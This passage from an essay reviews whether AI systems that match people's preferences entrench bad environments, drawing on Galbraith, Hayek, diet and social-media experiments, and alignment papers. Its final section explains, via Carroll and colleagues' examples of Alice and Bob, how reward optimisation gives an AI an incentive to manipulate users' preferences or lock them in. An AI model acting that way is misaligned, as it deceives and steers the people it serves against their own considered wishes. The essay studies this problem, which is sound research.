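False beliefs are easier to deal with. If she picks a breakfast cereal because she thinks it has little sugar, the assistant can tell her how much it has and let her choose again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a reasonable target in cases like this. Kazeev and Phan (2026) note in *Position* that repetition can make a false claim feel truer, so an assistant that goes along with the mistake may make it worse.

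Addiction can make a person's purchases conflict with her second-order preferences. A system that learns only from purchases will keep recommending cigarettes to a smoker who resolves every Sunday to quit, so it also needs evidence such as what she says about quitting. Kanwal and Tran describe a related but much more common problem, in which people plan to wait for the better of two options while both are far off, but often take the quicker one once it is available. A person may therefore give a meal planner a different answer about Thursday's dinner on Sunday than on Thursday evening.

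Social norms can influence people in two ways, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Sometimes a person follows a norm because it is convenient, and sometimes the influence is part of what she cares about, as with a parent's concern for a child. An AI that tried to remove every social influence would remove the parent's concern along with the norms people follow for convenience. Norms also limit what an AI can achieve by advising one person at a time. If it persuades one employee to stop drinking at work dinners, her colleagues will still expect her to drink.

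When asking a question creates the preference, the AI has no earlier preference to recover. The AI could ask the user to score two menus out of ten and also to choose between them. If her answers conflict, it could treat that as a sign that she hasn't made up her mind.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

If surroundings act on preferences in this many ways, they presumably act on all of them, including the ones nobody wants to criticise. Two economists argued over this problem around 1960. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the belief that a rich country must keep raising output because people want more goods. He argued that production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. This happens passively, when one household's purchases make the neighbours want the same things, and actively, through advertising and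 salesmanship.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons arrive on their own, we should applaud his efforts to find the goods. But if he cultivated them himself and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. In that case production "only fills a void that it has itself created". Galbraith therefore thought it wrong to assume that people are better off when production is higher, since they also have more wants to satisfy.

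Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepted that people would not want most goods if their society didn't provide them. He suggested that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want nearly everything else by seeing what others enjoy. But if learning a want from others made it unimportant, he argued, the whole cultural achievement of humanity would be unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach pupils to love poetry, and we don't think less of the pupils' enjoyment because a teacher caused it.

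This isn't quite fair to Galbraith, who allowed that society might have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected to wants being created by the same process that satisfies them. But he also wrote that urgent wants must originate with the individual, which is the claim Hayek attacked. The example of literature counts against Galbraith's objection too, because writing novels creates people who want to read novels.

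Hayek's reply works equally well against any objection to preference matching that relies only on where a preference came from. The meal planner's user learned to like sweet ribs from the people around her, but someone who loves lentil soup learned that from other people too. If being caused by her environment counts against her preference, it counts against everyone else's preferences too.

The objection must also give a reason to think that a particular environment made someone's preferences less reliable. We normally treat a person's preferences as evidence of what is good for her because she has tried some of the alternatives and knows roughly what follows from each. Growing up with only one shop deprives her of that experience and knowledge, whereas a good literature lesson gives a pupil something new to compare. A thermometer next to a radiator may happen to show the right temperature,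 but we have little reason to rely on it. Similarly, a poor environment weakens the evidence that a preference provides without showing that the preference is wrong.

This version survives Hayek's reply, but it covers fewer cases. It applies to someone who grew up eating only lentils and greens, even if her resulting tastes are healthy, but not to someone who knows what sugar does, has cooked all sorts of food for years and still likes the ribs best. To show that a preference is bad for someone, and not just unreliable evidence, the critic needs a further standard, such as her health or what she says about her own life. People disagree about which standards to use.

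Galbraith similarly needed to ask whether a person is better off having a want and satisfying it than having neither, rather than whether the want came first. People are usually better off for wanting and reading novels, but a person may not be better off for having a craving that leaves her where she started once she has satisfied it.

Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. He thought this impossible, because each producer competes with all the others and consumers learn mostly from one another. An AI assistant that planned all of someone's dinners would influence her tastes more than a single cereal advertisement does, though she would still eat with friends and walk past restaurants. Such influence would be a reason to worry about AI that shapes preferences, even if the preferences it starts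 with are perfectly good.

### Three diagnoses in AI alignment

Three recent papers apply these ideas to AI, and they disagree about what is wrong with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is that a ranking leaves out the values and reasons from which people construct their preferences. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where she can, and then decides. The meal planner's user might judge dinners by taste, health and cost. Her childhood diet could have shaped her tastes, a misleading label could have changed her view of what is healthy, and tiredness could affect her final choice. A score of nine for the ribs doesn't show which of these influenced it.

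Expected utility theory can't settle this, because it only requires preferences to be consistent. The hardest cases, in their view, are those where someone's preferences have drifted or adapted, because the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old. An AI could optimise the person's current preferences, at the risk of manipulating them. It could try to respect only legitimate changes, but there is no agreed way to identify these. Or it could add up the preferences of the person's past, present and future selves, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

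For Kanwal and Tran, the trouble is that alignment researchers treat preferences as a fixed target outside the system. They argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and that all of these change as people interact with the world and with AI. They write the process as

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

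Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, b is her beliefs, a is the AI's action, and m is how the interface presents things and asks for input. The formula gives the probability of each possible next state given the current one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the system acts. Here the preferences change along with everything else, so the AI helps produce the signals that developers use to judge it. If success means satisfying whatever preferences people express, a system that respects its users can score the same as one that has taught them to want what it offers.

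Kanwal and Tran think people construct all their preferences, so they don't object to outside influence as such, which they call natural and expected. But they describe some preferences as distorted, citing examples such as addiction and misinformation, and they regard public health campaigns as a proper response. So they also need a way to tell good influence from bad. Their model includes a quantity for a person's true well-being over time, which combines objective flourishing with satisfied preferences, but they acknowledge that no one can observe it directly. Nussbaum and the preference utilitarian disagree on the normative question of how to combine the two parts.

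Kazeev and Phan argue that even coherent, locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. They consider this a deeper problem than preferences describing people's values incompletely, and so reject the diagnosis of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Their main example is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East. Where officials apply the rules selectively, relying on a cousin at the ministry is sensible. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences rational adaptations to extractive institutions, which a small elite runs for its own profit. An AI that drafts messages to such contacts for everyone strengthens the habits that keep those institutions going.

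Kazeev and Phan give the fullest defence of the claim that matching preferences keeps a bad environment in place. They argue that values and institutions support each other. If everyone believes that the system is rigged, few people start a business that depends on trusting strangers. Those who try tend to fail, and other people take the failures as proof that the belief was right. An AI that repeats people's values back to them can make this worse only if those values have some effect of their own and don't merely reflect the institutions. Kazeev and Phan cite research on Africa which found that descendants of the groups most exposed to the slave trades trust other people less today, long after the trades ended.

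That research supports the view that values can outlast the conditions that produced them, but it doesn't measure how an AI affects those values. The survey evidence is also weaker than it looks, because most of it covers people's beliefs and behavior rather than their preferences. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said in the World Values Survey that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, and 54% of Lebanese citizens in another survey said they had used connections to obtain public services. Either group might still prefer a system without *wasta*. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, which is closer to a preference, but people may excuse things they don't want.

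The *wasta* case also changes the argument, because Elster, Sen and Nussbaum were concerned with people whose preferences served them badly. The man who messages his cousin may know exactly what he is doing, and he may get the job. His preference is a good guide to his own interests, but acting on it harms applicants who have no cousin at the ministry. To object to an AI that helps him, Kazeev and Phan need a different normative premise, that preferences formed under bad institutions can be poor guides to what is good for everyone. The meal planner troubles them less, since they list dietary defaults among the local conventions an AI should adapt to.

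## What evidence shows that food, media and social surroundings change preferences?

Nearly all the experiments relevant to the objection test its claim that surroundings partly cause people's preferences. In an ideal experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to different surroundings and measure their preferences before and after, giving everyone the same options. They would then return everyone to their old surroundings to see whether the change lasted. Few studies come close, and some of the best known don't measure preferences.

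People can do more of something without wanting it more. Someone who eats more biscuits than last year may have come to like them, but she may also keep more of them in the cupboard, or eat them too fast to notice that she is full. Researchers have measured liking (how pleasant people find something), wanting, choice, belief and consumption. A change in liking, in wanting or in choice among the same options is good evidence that a preference has changed. A change in consumption is much weaker evidence, although consumption is the easiest of these for an AI to record.

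### Snacks and sweetness

In *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing*, Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023) gave 49 people of normal weight two yoghurts a day for eight weeks on top of their usual food. Of these, 26 got yoghurt high in fat and sugar, and the other 23 got yoghurt with the same calories but little fat or sugar. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone tasted puddings with four levels of fat and apple juice with four levels of sugar, and rated how much they liked and wanted each.

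Compared with the other group, the people on the rich yoghurt came to want the fat-free pudding less. Animal experiments had led the researchers to expect that this group would also come to like it less, and a comparison made for that reason supported this. But the overall test for liking, across all four puddings, was not significant (p = 0.31). The rich-yoghurt group also wanted the fattiest pudding less, which doesn't fit a simple shift in taste towards fat.

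The result for wanting is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports p = 0.039 for the overall test, but the test statistic beside it (F = 2.56, with 3 and 135 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. One of these figures may be a misprint. The brain scans gave clearer results. After eight weeks of rich yoghurt, several brain regions responded more strongly to a milkshake and to the signal that one was coming. A stronger brain response may precede a change in preference, but it is not itself a change in preference.

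For sugar, the two groups did not differ, and both came to want the least sweet juices less. CECAD, a research cluster that helped fund the work, says in its press release *Sweets change our brain* (2023) that the researchers assume the preference for sugary foods will continue after the study. This is odd, because the trial found no such preference attributable to the rich yoghurt, and it ended with the tests at eight weeks. In *A short-term, high-caloric diet has prolonged effects on brain insulin action*, healthy men briefly added sweet and fatty snacks to their normal diet. They became less sensitive to rewards, but their food cravings did not change. The effect on reward sensitivity disappeared within a week of their return to normal eating, though some brain regions still responded less to insulin at that point.

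*The Sweet Tooth Trial*, by Cad, Mars and colleagues, found that eating more sweet food did not make people like sweetness more. The researchers supplied 180 healthy adults in the Netherlands with about half their food for six months. Sweet products made up 7% of the supplied food for one group, 35% for a second and 80% for a third. The researchers told participants that the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9% guessed its purpose. At each visit, participants tasted lemonades, custards and cakes at five levels of sweetness and rated how much they liked each from 0 to 100.

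Over the six months, the three groups did not differ in how their liking changed (p = 0.56), nor in changes in weight or in the share of sweet food they chose at a free breakfast (p = 0.43 for the share). Four months after the researchers stopped supplying food, people in all three groups had returned to eating about as much sweet food as they had at the start.

Cad and colleagues planned for the low-sweetness group to get 10–15% of its energy from sweet food and the high-sweetness group 40–45%, but participants reported getting 14% and 27%. The high group had increased its share by only about four percentage points (about ten by weight), so the trial doesn't show what a very sweet diet would do. The low group had cut its share by almost a third, so the trial is a better test of cutting down on sweet food.

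Companies with an interest in the result also helped pay for the trial. Firms that sell sweet products gain if people believe that sweetness doesn't create a taste for more of it. *Sweet tooth*, the trial's entry in the Dutch medical research register Onderzoek met Mensen, lists the International Sweeteners Association, the American Beverage Association and Unilever among the sources of support. The nutrition researcher Marion Nestle (2026) singled out the trial for this funding in *Industry-funded study of the week*. But Cad and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, and they first analysed the data without knowing which group was which, so they had little room to influence the result.

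Other trials support the same conclusion. According to the review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, people who cut back on sweet food for three to six months did not come to prefer less sweetness. People who ate a lot of sweet food for less than a month tended to prefer it less afterwards, perhaps because they had had enough of it. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* describes a year-long trial in which people who were trying to keep weight off either used low-calorie sweeteners or avoided them. Only those who avoided them came to like sweet foods more, the opposite of what we would expect if people came to prefer the tastes they were used to.

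### Salt, familiar dishes and rewards

Salt seems to work differently from sweetness. Cad and colleagues note that people's preference for salt rises and falls with the amount in their diet. In a small trial that Mary Bertino and colleagues published in 1982, adults who kept to a low-sodium diet for five months came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers. Cad and colleagues also accept that repeated experience can make people prefer a particular food or flavour, even though it doesn't change their preference for sweetness in general. A girl who often eats glazed ribs may come to love them without acquiring a greater taste for sugar.

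How people get a food can also affect how much they value it. Bauer, Schröder and colleagues tested this with 214 first graders (*Rewarding behavior with a sweet food strengthens its valuation*, 2021). Some children received a sweet food for doing a mental task, and others received the same food without doing anything. Those who had earned it valued it more afterwards, a change that the amount of sugar they ate can't explain.

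These findings weaken part of the case against the meal-planning assistant. If six months of sweeter or plainer food barely affects how much adults like sweetness, a month of the assistant's menus probably won't either. Some of its user's sweet tooth may not come from her surroundings, since people are born liking sweetness. The problem would then be that this taste evolved when sugar was scarce, and she lives where sugar is cheap and plentiful. Satisfying the taste could still harm her, even if her childhood hadn't distorted it. A comment from Wageningen University, where Cad and colleagues did much of the work, suggests that if people have little control over their tastes, perhaps the food industry and the wider environment should bear more of the responsibility.

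However, her childhood may have affected her in ways these trials didn't test, since their participants were adults and six months is short compared with fifteen years of family dinners. She may like particular dishes because she grew up with them, and prefer a lot of salt because she has always had it. She may also never have tasted well-cooked lentils. There is better evidence that her surroundings gave her a taste for salty food and familiar dishes than that they gave her a taste for sweetness.

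### Eating more without liking it more

The best-known experiment on industrial food mainly measured how much people ate. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health admitted 20 adults to a research ward for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on ultra-processed food (roughly, industrially made products such as ready meals and packaged snacks) and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same data, reports that Hall's team offered twice as much food as people needed and matched the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fibre. Participants ate alone and could eat as much or as little as they liked.

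The review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that participants ate 508 more kilocalories a day (standard error 106) on an ultra-processed diet than on an unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the unprocessed diet, so the effect was large and reversed as soon as the food changed.

But the participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant and filling. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* uses this finding to argue against the theory that people overeat ultra-processed food because it is unnaturally delicious. Its explanation is that the food has more calories per mouthful and people eat it faster. An AI that learned from how much people ate would have concluded that they preferred the ultra-processed meals, whereas one that learned from their ratings would have found no preference.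 Hall's trial is good evidence against treating consumption as a record of what people want, but it doesn't show that the food changed what they wanted.

A later trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, tested whether processing matters when both diets follow official advice. Researchers in England gave 55 overweight or obese adults both diets, for eight weeks each. The participants normally got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The main outcome was weight, which is even weaker evidence about preferences than the amount people eat. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that the feeding trials so far have each included roughly 10 to 55 people and lasted between two days and eight weeks. None has lasted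 long enough to show whether people who live on ultra-processed food for years come to prefer it.

### Feeds and phones

Social media companies usually rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for users with the posts they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said that such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked for them.

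This is a gap between revealed and stated preferences at one moment. Milli and colleagues did not test whether months of such posts would lead users to want more of them. They did test a remedy, ranking posts by what users said they preferred. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have increased the share of posts that agreed with users' existing opinions. A company that followed its users' stated preferences could therefore spare them some hostility but also make them less likely to see an argument that might change their minds.

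Habit is easier to demonstrate. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid some of them to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. Those who were paid cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. So using an app today makes people use it more later, and part of the habit fades when they cut back.

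Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own screen time in advance. Those participants used the apps for 22 fewer minutes a day over twelve weeks, without being paid to cut back. From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but people's use of the limits is direct evidence of a second-order preference, since they chose to restrain what they expected to want later. The experiment measured consumption and choice, so it doesn't show whether heavy users enjoy the apps more than light users do.

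### Switching an algorithm on and off

Social media feeds at first seemed to have no effect on political opinion. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months. The change reduced engagement and substantially altered the political content users saw, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

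*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that Guess and colleagues had only switched an algorithm off. If an algorithm affects people when they start using it and the effect lasts, switching it off later will change nothing. X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

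| Outcome | Algorithm on, for people who had it off (1,206 people) | Algorithm off, for people who had it on (3,759 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9, not significant |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0, not significant |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8, not significant |
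| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2, not significant |

(The row on accounts covers only the 2,387 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers collected.) People who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and feelings towards the two parties didn't change.

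The policy question comes closest to measuring a preference, because participants ranked areas such as immigration and inflation by how much priority they should have. Their views on Trump and Zelensky combined preferences with beliefs about what the two men had done. The change seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to be sure. If that pattern is real, the algorithm strengthened leanings that people already had more than it created new ones.

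Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite effect. The researchers tested this in a group three times as large, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference. But the comparison is between two sets of people who had chosen different feeds beforehand, and nobody in the experiment went onto the algorithm and then came off it again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and had changed X's default setting. The results held up when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but the researchers acknowledge that the two sets may also differ in ways the study didn't measure, such as how much people like to be in control.

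The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm changing whom people follow. It showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then also appear in the chronological feed. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

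So a user who switches the algorithm off doesn't return to her old surroundings. Her opinions may last because she has really changed her mind, or because she still reads the activists she found through the algorithm, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. People who leave a platform altogether lose both the algorithm and the accounts it led them to, and studies of them have found more of an effect. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

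The same mechanism is relevant to the premise that an AI can keep poor surroundings in place. A recommender would normally treat a user's choice to follow an account as evidence of what the user prefers. On X, the algorithm had partly caused that choice, which continued to shape what people read after the algorithm was turned off. The study doesn't show the whole loop that the critics describe, because Gauthier and colleagues did not measure what the algorithm learned from the new follows. It also covers only one platform in one year. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, but a platform with a different owner or formula could push its users in another direction or in none.

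Guess and colleagues' result is still useful evidence because it covers two platforms during an election, when political posts might matter most. Gauthier and colleagues also mention related studies of Meta's platforms that found no effect on attitudes, even though users mostly saw posts from people who agreed with them. But an independent experiment on X used a browser extension to move posts expressing contempt for democracy or for political opponents up or down people's feeds, and this changed how they felt about the other party. These results suggest that feeds can slightly influence opinions on current issues, but that affecting deeper loyalties within a few weeks takes a stronger intervention.

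### What other people do

Other people can change what someone chooses without changing what she prefers. A student may use Instagram because everyone in her year does, and still wish that none of them did. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in experiments with college students, with real money at stake. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram while others kept using it, which is the usual way to measure what a product is worth to its users. They also asked how students would value everyone giving it up together.

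A 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues found that, on average, student users wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid about $28 and $10 respectively for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. By the usual measure, the students gained from both platforms. They lost from both when the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use each platform, such as missing out on what their friends are doing. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the product not to exist.

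A student in this position would rather use Instagram while her friends do, but would prefer that none of them used it. Her friends determine which situation she is in, without changing either preference. An AI that watched her open the app forty times a day would correctly infer that she would rather be on it than be the only one off it. It would be wrong to infer that she is glad the app exists, and it couldn't discover the mistake from her behaviour, because she has never had the chance to choose for everyone. The experiment covers college students and two apps. It also relies on how people value a joint exit that few of them have experienced, and they might feel differently after a month without TikTok.

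People can also misjudge what others think. In Saudi Arabia, husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied about 500 young married men in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men, chosen at random, the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

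Among the men who knew the true figure, 32% signed up, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others, and 6% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The increase in employment was small and not statistically significant. Most of the men had already supported women's work, so the information changed their choices by correcting a belief. Before they received it, anyone who inferred their preferences from their behavior would have concluded that many of them opposed women working.

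Both experiments show that surroundings can hide preferences or discourage people from acting on them, which is a narrower claim than the premise that surroundings cause preferences. This is a problem for any method that learns from behaviour, but it is easier to deal with than a preference produced by surroundings, because the earlier preference can still be discovered, as the Riyadh researchers did by asking people in private.

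Experiments on norms seldom test whether people come to want different things. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which researchers added automated agents to a network of people. The agents only encouraged particular pairs to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the network. But the experiment measured only behaviour, and people who cooperate more because their neighbours do may care about others no more than before.

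### Slower influences

The claim that matters most to the objection is that the conditions people grow up in shape their preferences. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning children to rich and poor childhoods, so they have to compare people whose lives already differed. Kanwal and Tran draw on large international surveys in which values differ between generations, and these differences correlate with economic security and stable institutions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart explained this by arguing that early conditions shape people's core values and that societies change as younger generations replace older ones.

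That account is plausible, and the surveys cover far longer periods than any trial. But people born in 1940 and 1980 also differ in schooling, religion, technology and age, so surveys can't show how much of the difference in values comes from security in childhood. They also can't show whether someone who moves from insecure to secure surroundings at forty changes her values, and she may not if Inglehart is right that early conditions have a lasting effect.

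There is better experimental evidence for a process that works within minutes. Kanwal and Tran report that people who have chosen between two options often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when they had no strong preference to begin with. Suppose the meal planner's user is indifferent between two dinners and picks the one at the top of the list. She may like that dish a little more next time, and the assistant, having recorded her choice, may put it at the top again. The order of the list would then have helped shape her taste. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with single choices, so it is uncertain how far such small changes add up over hundreds of dinners.

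### Which effects are well supported, and which reverse?

Each rating below applies only to the outcome in its row. There can be good evidence that people eat or scroll more without good evidence that they have come to like the food or media more.

| Influence | What it may change | Support | Does the effect reverse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More or less sweet food, in adults | Liking for sweetness | Weak: several trials found no lasting change in the expected direction | Little sign of an effect to reverse |
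| A daily fatty, sugary snack | Wanting and liking low-fat food | Mixed: one small trial, with borderline results | Unknown |
| More or less salt | Preferred saltiness | Fairly good, though the trials are small | Yes, preference seems to follow intake |
| Ultra-processed food | Amount eaten and weight | Good over a few weeks | Yes, within two weeks |
| Regular use of apps | Later use | Good | Partly, over several weeks |
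| Algorithmic feeds | Opinions on current issues | Mixed: a small effect on X, none detected on Meta's platforms | Switching the feed off had no detectable effect; leaving the platform may |
| Friends who use an app | Choice to use it | Good for students and two apps | Probably, if everyone leaves together |
| False beliefs about what others think | Willingness to act on a preference | Good, but from one experiment in one city | Yes, after correct information |
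| Conditions in childhood | Core values | Suggestive: surveys, not experiments | Perhaps only as generations change |

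## What happens when an AI optimises preferences that can change?

An assistant that someone uses every day is part of their environment, so it may change some of the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Standard training methods ignore this because they treat preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan worked out some consequences of dropping that assumption.

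They begin with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant can't follow both instructions, and it may also have caused her change of mind. If developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat vegetables. Alice then eats badly, feels fine about it and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start.

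### A reward function the AI can alter

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

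S contains the possible states of the world and A the actions open to the AI. Θ contains the different ways the person might evaluate things, each written θ, and R_θ is the reward function that goes with each. T gives the probability of what comes next:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

So the AI's action a_t can affect both the next state of the world and how the person next evaluates things. Kanwal and Tran's formula has a similar structure but keeps beliefs separate from preferences. In a DR-MDP, θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Informally, R_θ is whatever a good reward-learning method would infer from her at that moment. If someone scores dinners just after a large lunch, her low scores count as a change in reward, even though most people would just say she was full.

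The best policy for a single reward function is the one with the highest expected total reward. When there are several reward functions, the best policy according to one may be terrible according to another. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. An engineer who tries to avoid the problem by treating θ as one more fact about the world, like the weather, would still have to decide how much Alice's later contentment counts against her earlier horror.

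### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content at each step or do nothing. Bob starts out unconvinced, and in that state he scores an exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposures at +100 each. If the AI then does nothing for a step, he goes back to being unconvinced. Counting inaction as zero, an AI that shows him the content at every one of H steps collects

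−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This comes to −100 over one step, zero over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. Over three or more steps, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone, even though he objected at the start.

The calculation scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which the researchers call real-time reward. This creates an influence incentive, meaning that the AI scores best by changing what Bob prefers, even though it seems natural to judge each moment by the preferences of the person living through it. Formally, there is an incentive if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing throughout. The AI needn't aim to convert Bob, because his reactions are part of the environment in which it collects reward, and training favours whatever sequence of actions collects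 the most.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward, because they count clicks, and users click according to what they want at the time. This interpretation rests on simplifying assumptions. The calculation for Bob proves that the objective can reward conversion, but the researchers made up his scores, so it doesn't show how large any such effect is in practice. Bob changes his mind completely after one exposure, whereas the algorithm on X shifted people's opinions only slightly in seven weeks.

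The same numbers could also describe a child who hates her first swimming lesson but enjoys every later one, provided there is no long break between them. An instructor who maximised real-time reward would take her into the water against her wishes, and most parents would approve. The mathematical structure is the same for the instructor and the AI that converts Bob, so anyone who objects only to the AI needs a separate account of which influence is legitimate.

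### How scoring by initial preferences produces lock-in

An obvious response is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out unconvinced, every exposure then subtracts 100 points, however much he might come to enjoy it, so the AI leaves him alone.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he begins using the system. Every exposure scores +100 under his initial preferences, so the AI shows him the content at every step. If he happens to change his mind, he will object to the next exposure, but the AI still scores it by his original preferences and converts him back. This is lock-in, and it is directly relevant to the objection to preference matching, which concerns people whose surroundings had shaped their preferences before anyone measured them. The meal-planning assistant's user is in the same position as Bob in this case.

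Developers do something like this when they learn a reward model first and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions. The researchers imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a personal reward model for a man called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns the model, we should expect it to encourage them later, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

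Companies could retrain the reward model every few months, but this may not help, because a locked-in person may express the same preferences again. Suppose Bob has a 1% chance of changing his mind at each step, and the AI converts him back at the next. He spends about 99% of his time convinced. A company that surveyed him once a month would nearly always find the same preferences and train the new reward model to match the old one. To learn anything new, the company would have to survey him in a rare unconvinced moment or stop showing him the content for a while before asking. Retraining works better when people's preferences shift for reasons the AI can't counteract.

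Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to become a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to start writing. But living as a poet would make him hate being one, and he would then score each further step at −10. The AI would keep encouraging him because his original self wanted it, even if the numbers were changed to make him far more miserable.

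### Long and short horizons

How far ahead the AI plans also matters. The paper's main theorem covers a simple class of cases where the person has two possible sets of preferences, the AI's actions have predictable effects, and a change from the first set to the second is permanent. Suppose the AI could earn a higher average reward per step in the long run after changing the person's preferences than it ever could without changing them. Then, if the planning horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change them.

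This is because the AI loses points only once by changing someone, but the gain continues. If conversion loses 1,000 points and then brings in an extra tenth of a point at each step, it makes up the loss after 10,000 steps, and any longer horizon favours it. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when left alone, but similar arithmetic applies to him. The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be in any real case, and it covers welcome changes as much as unwelcome ones. It also applies to the best possible policy, which training may fail to find.

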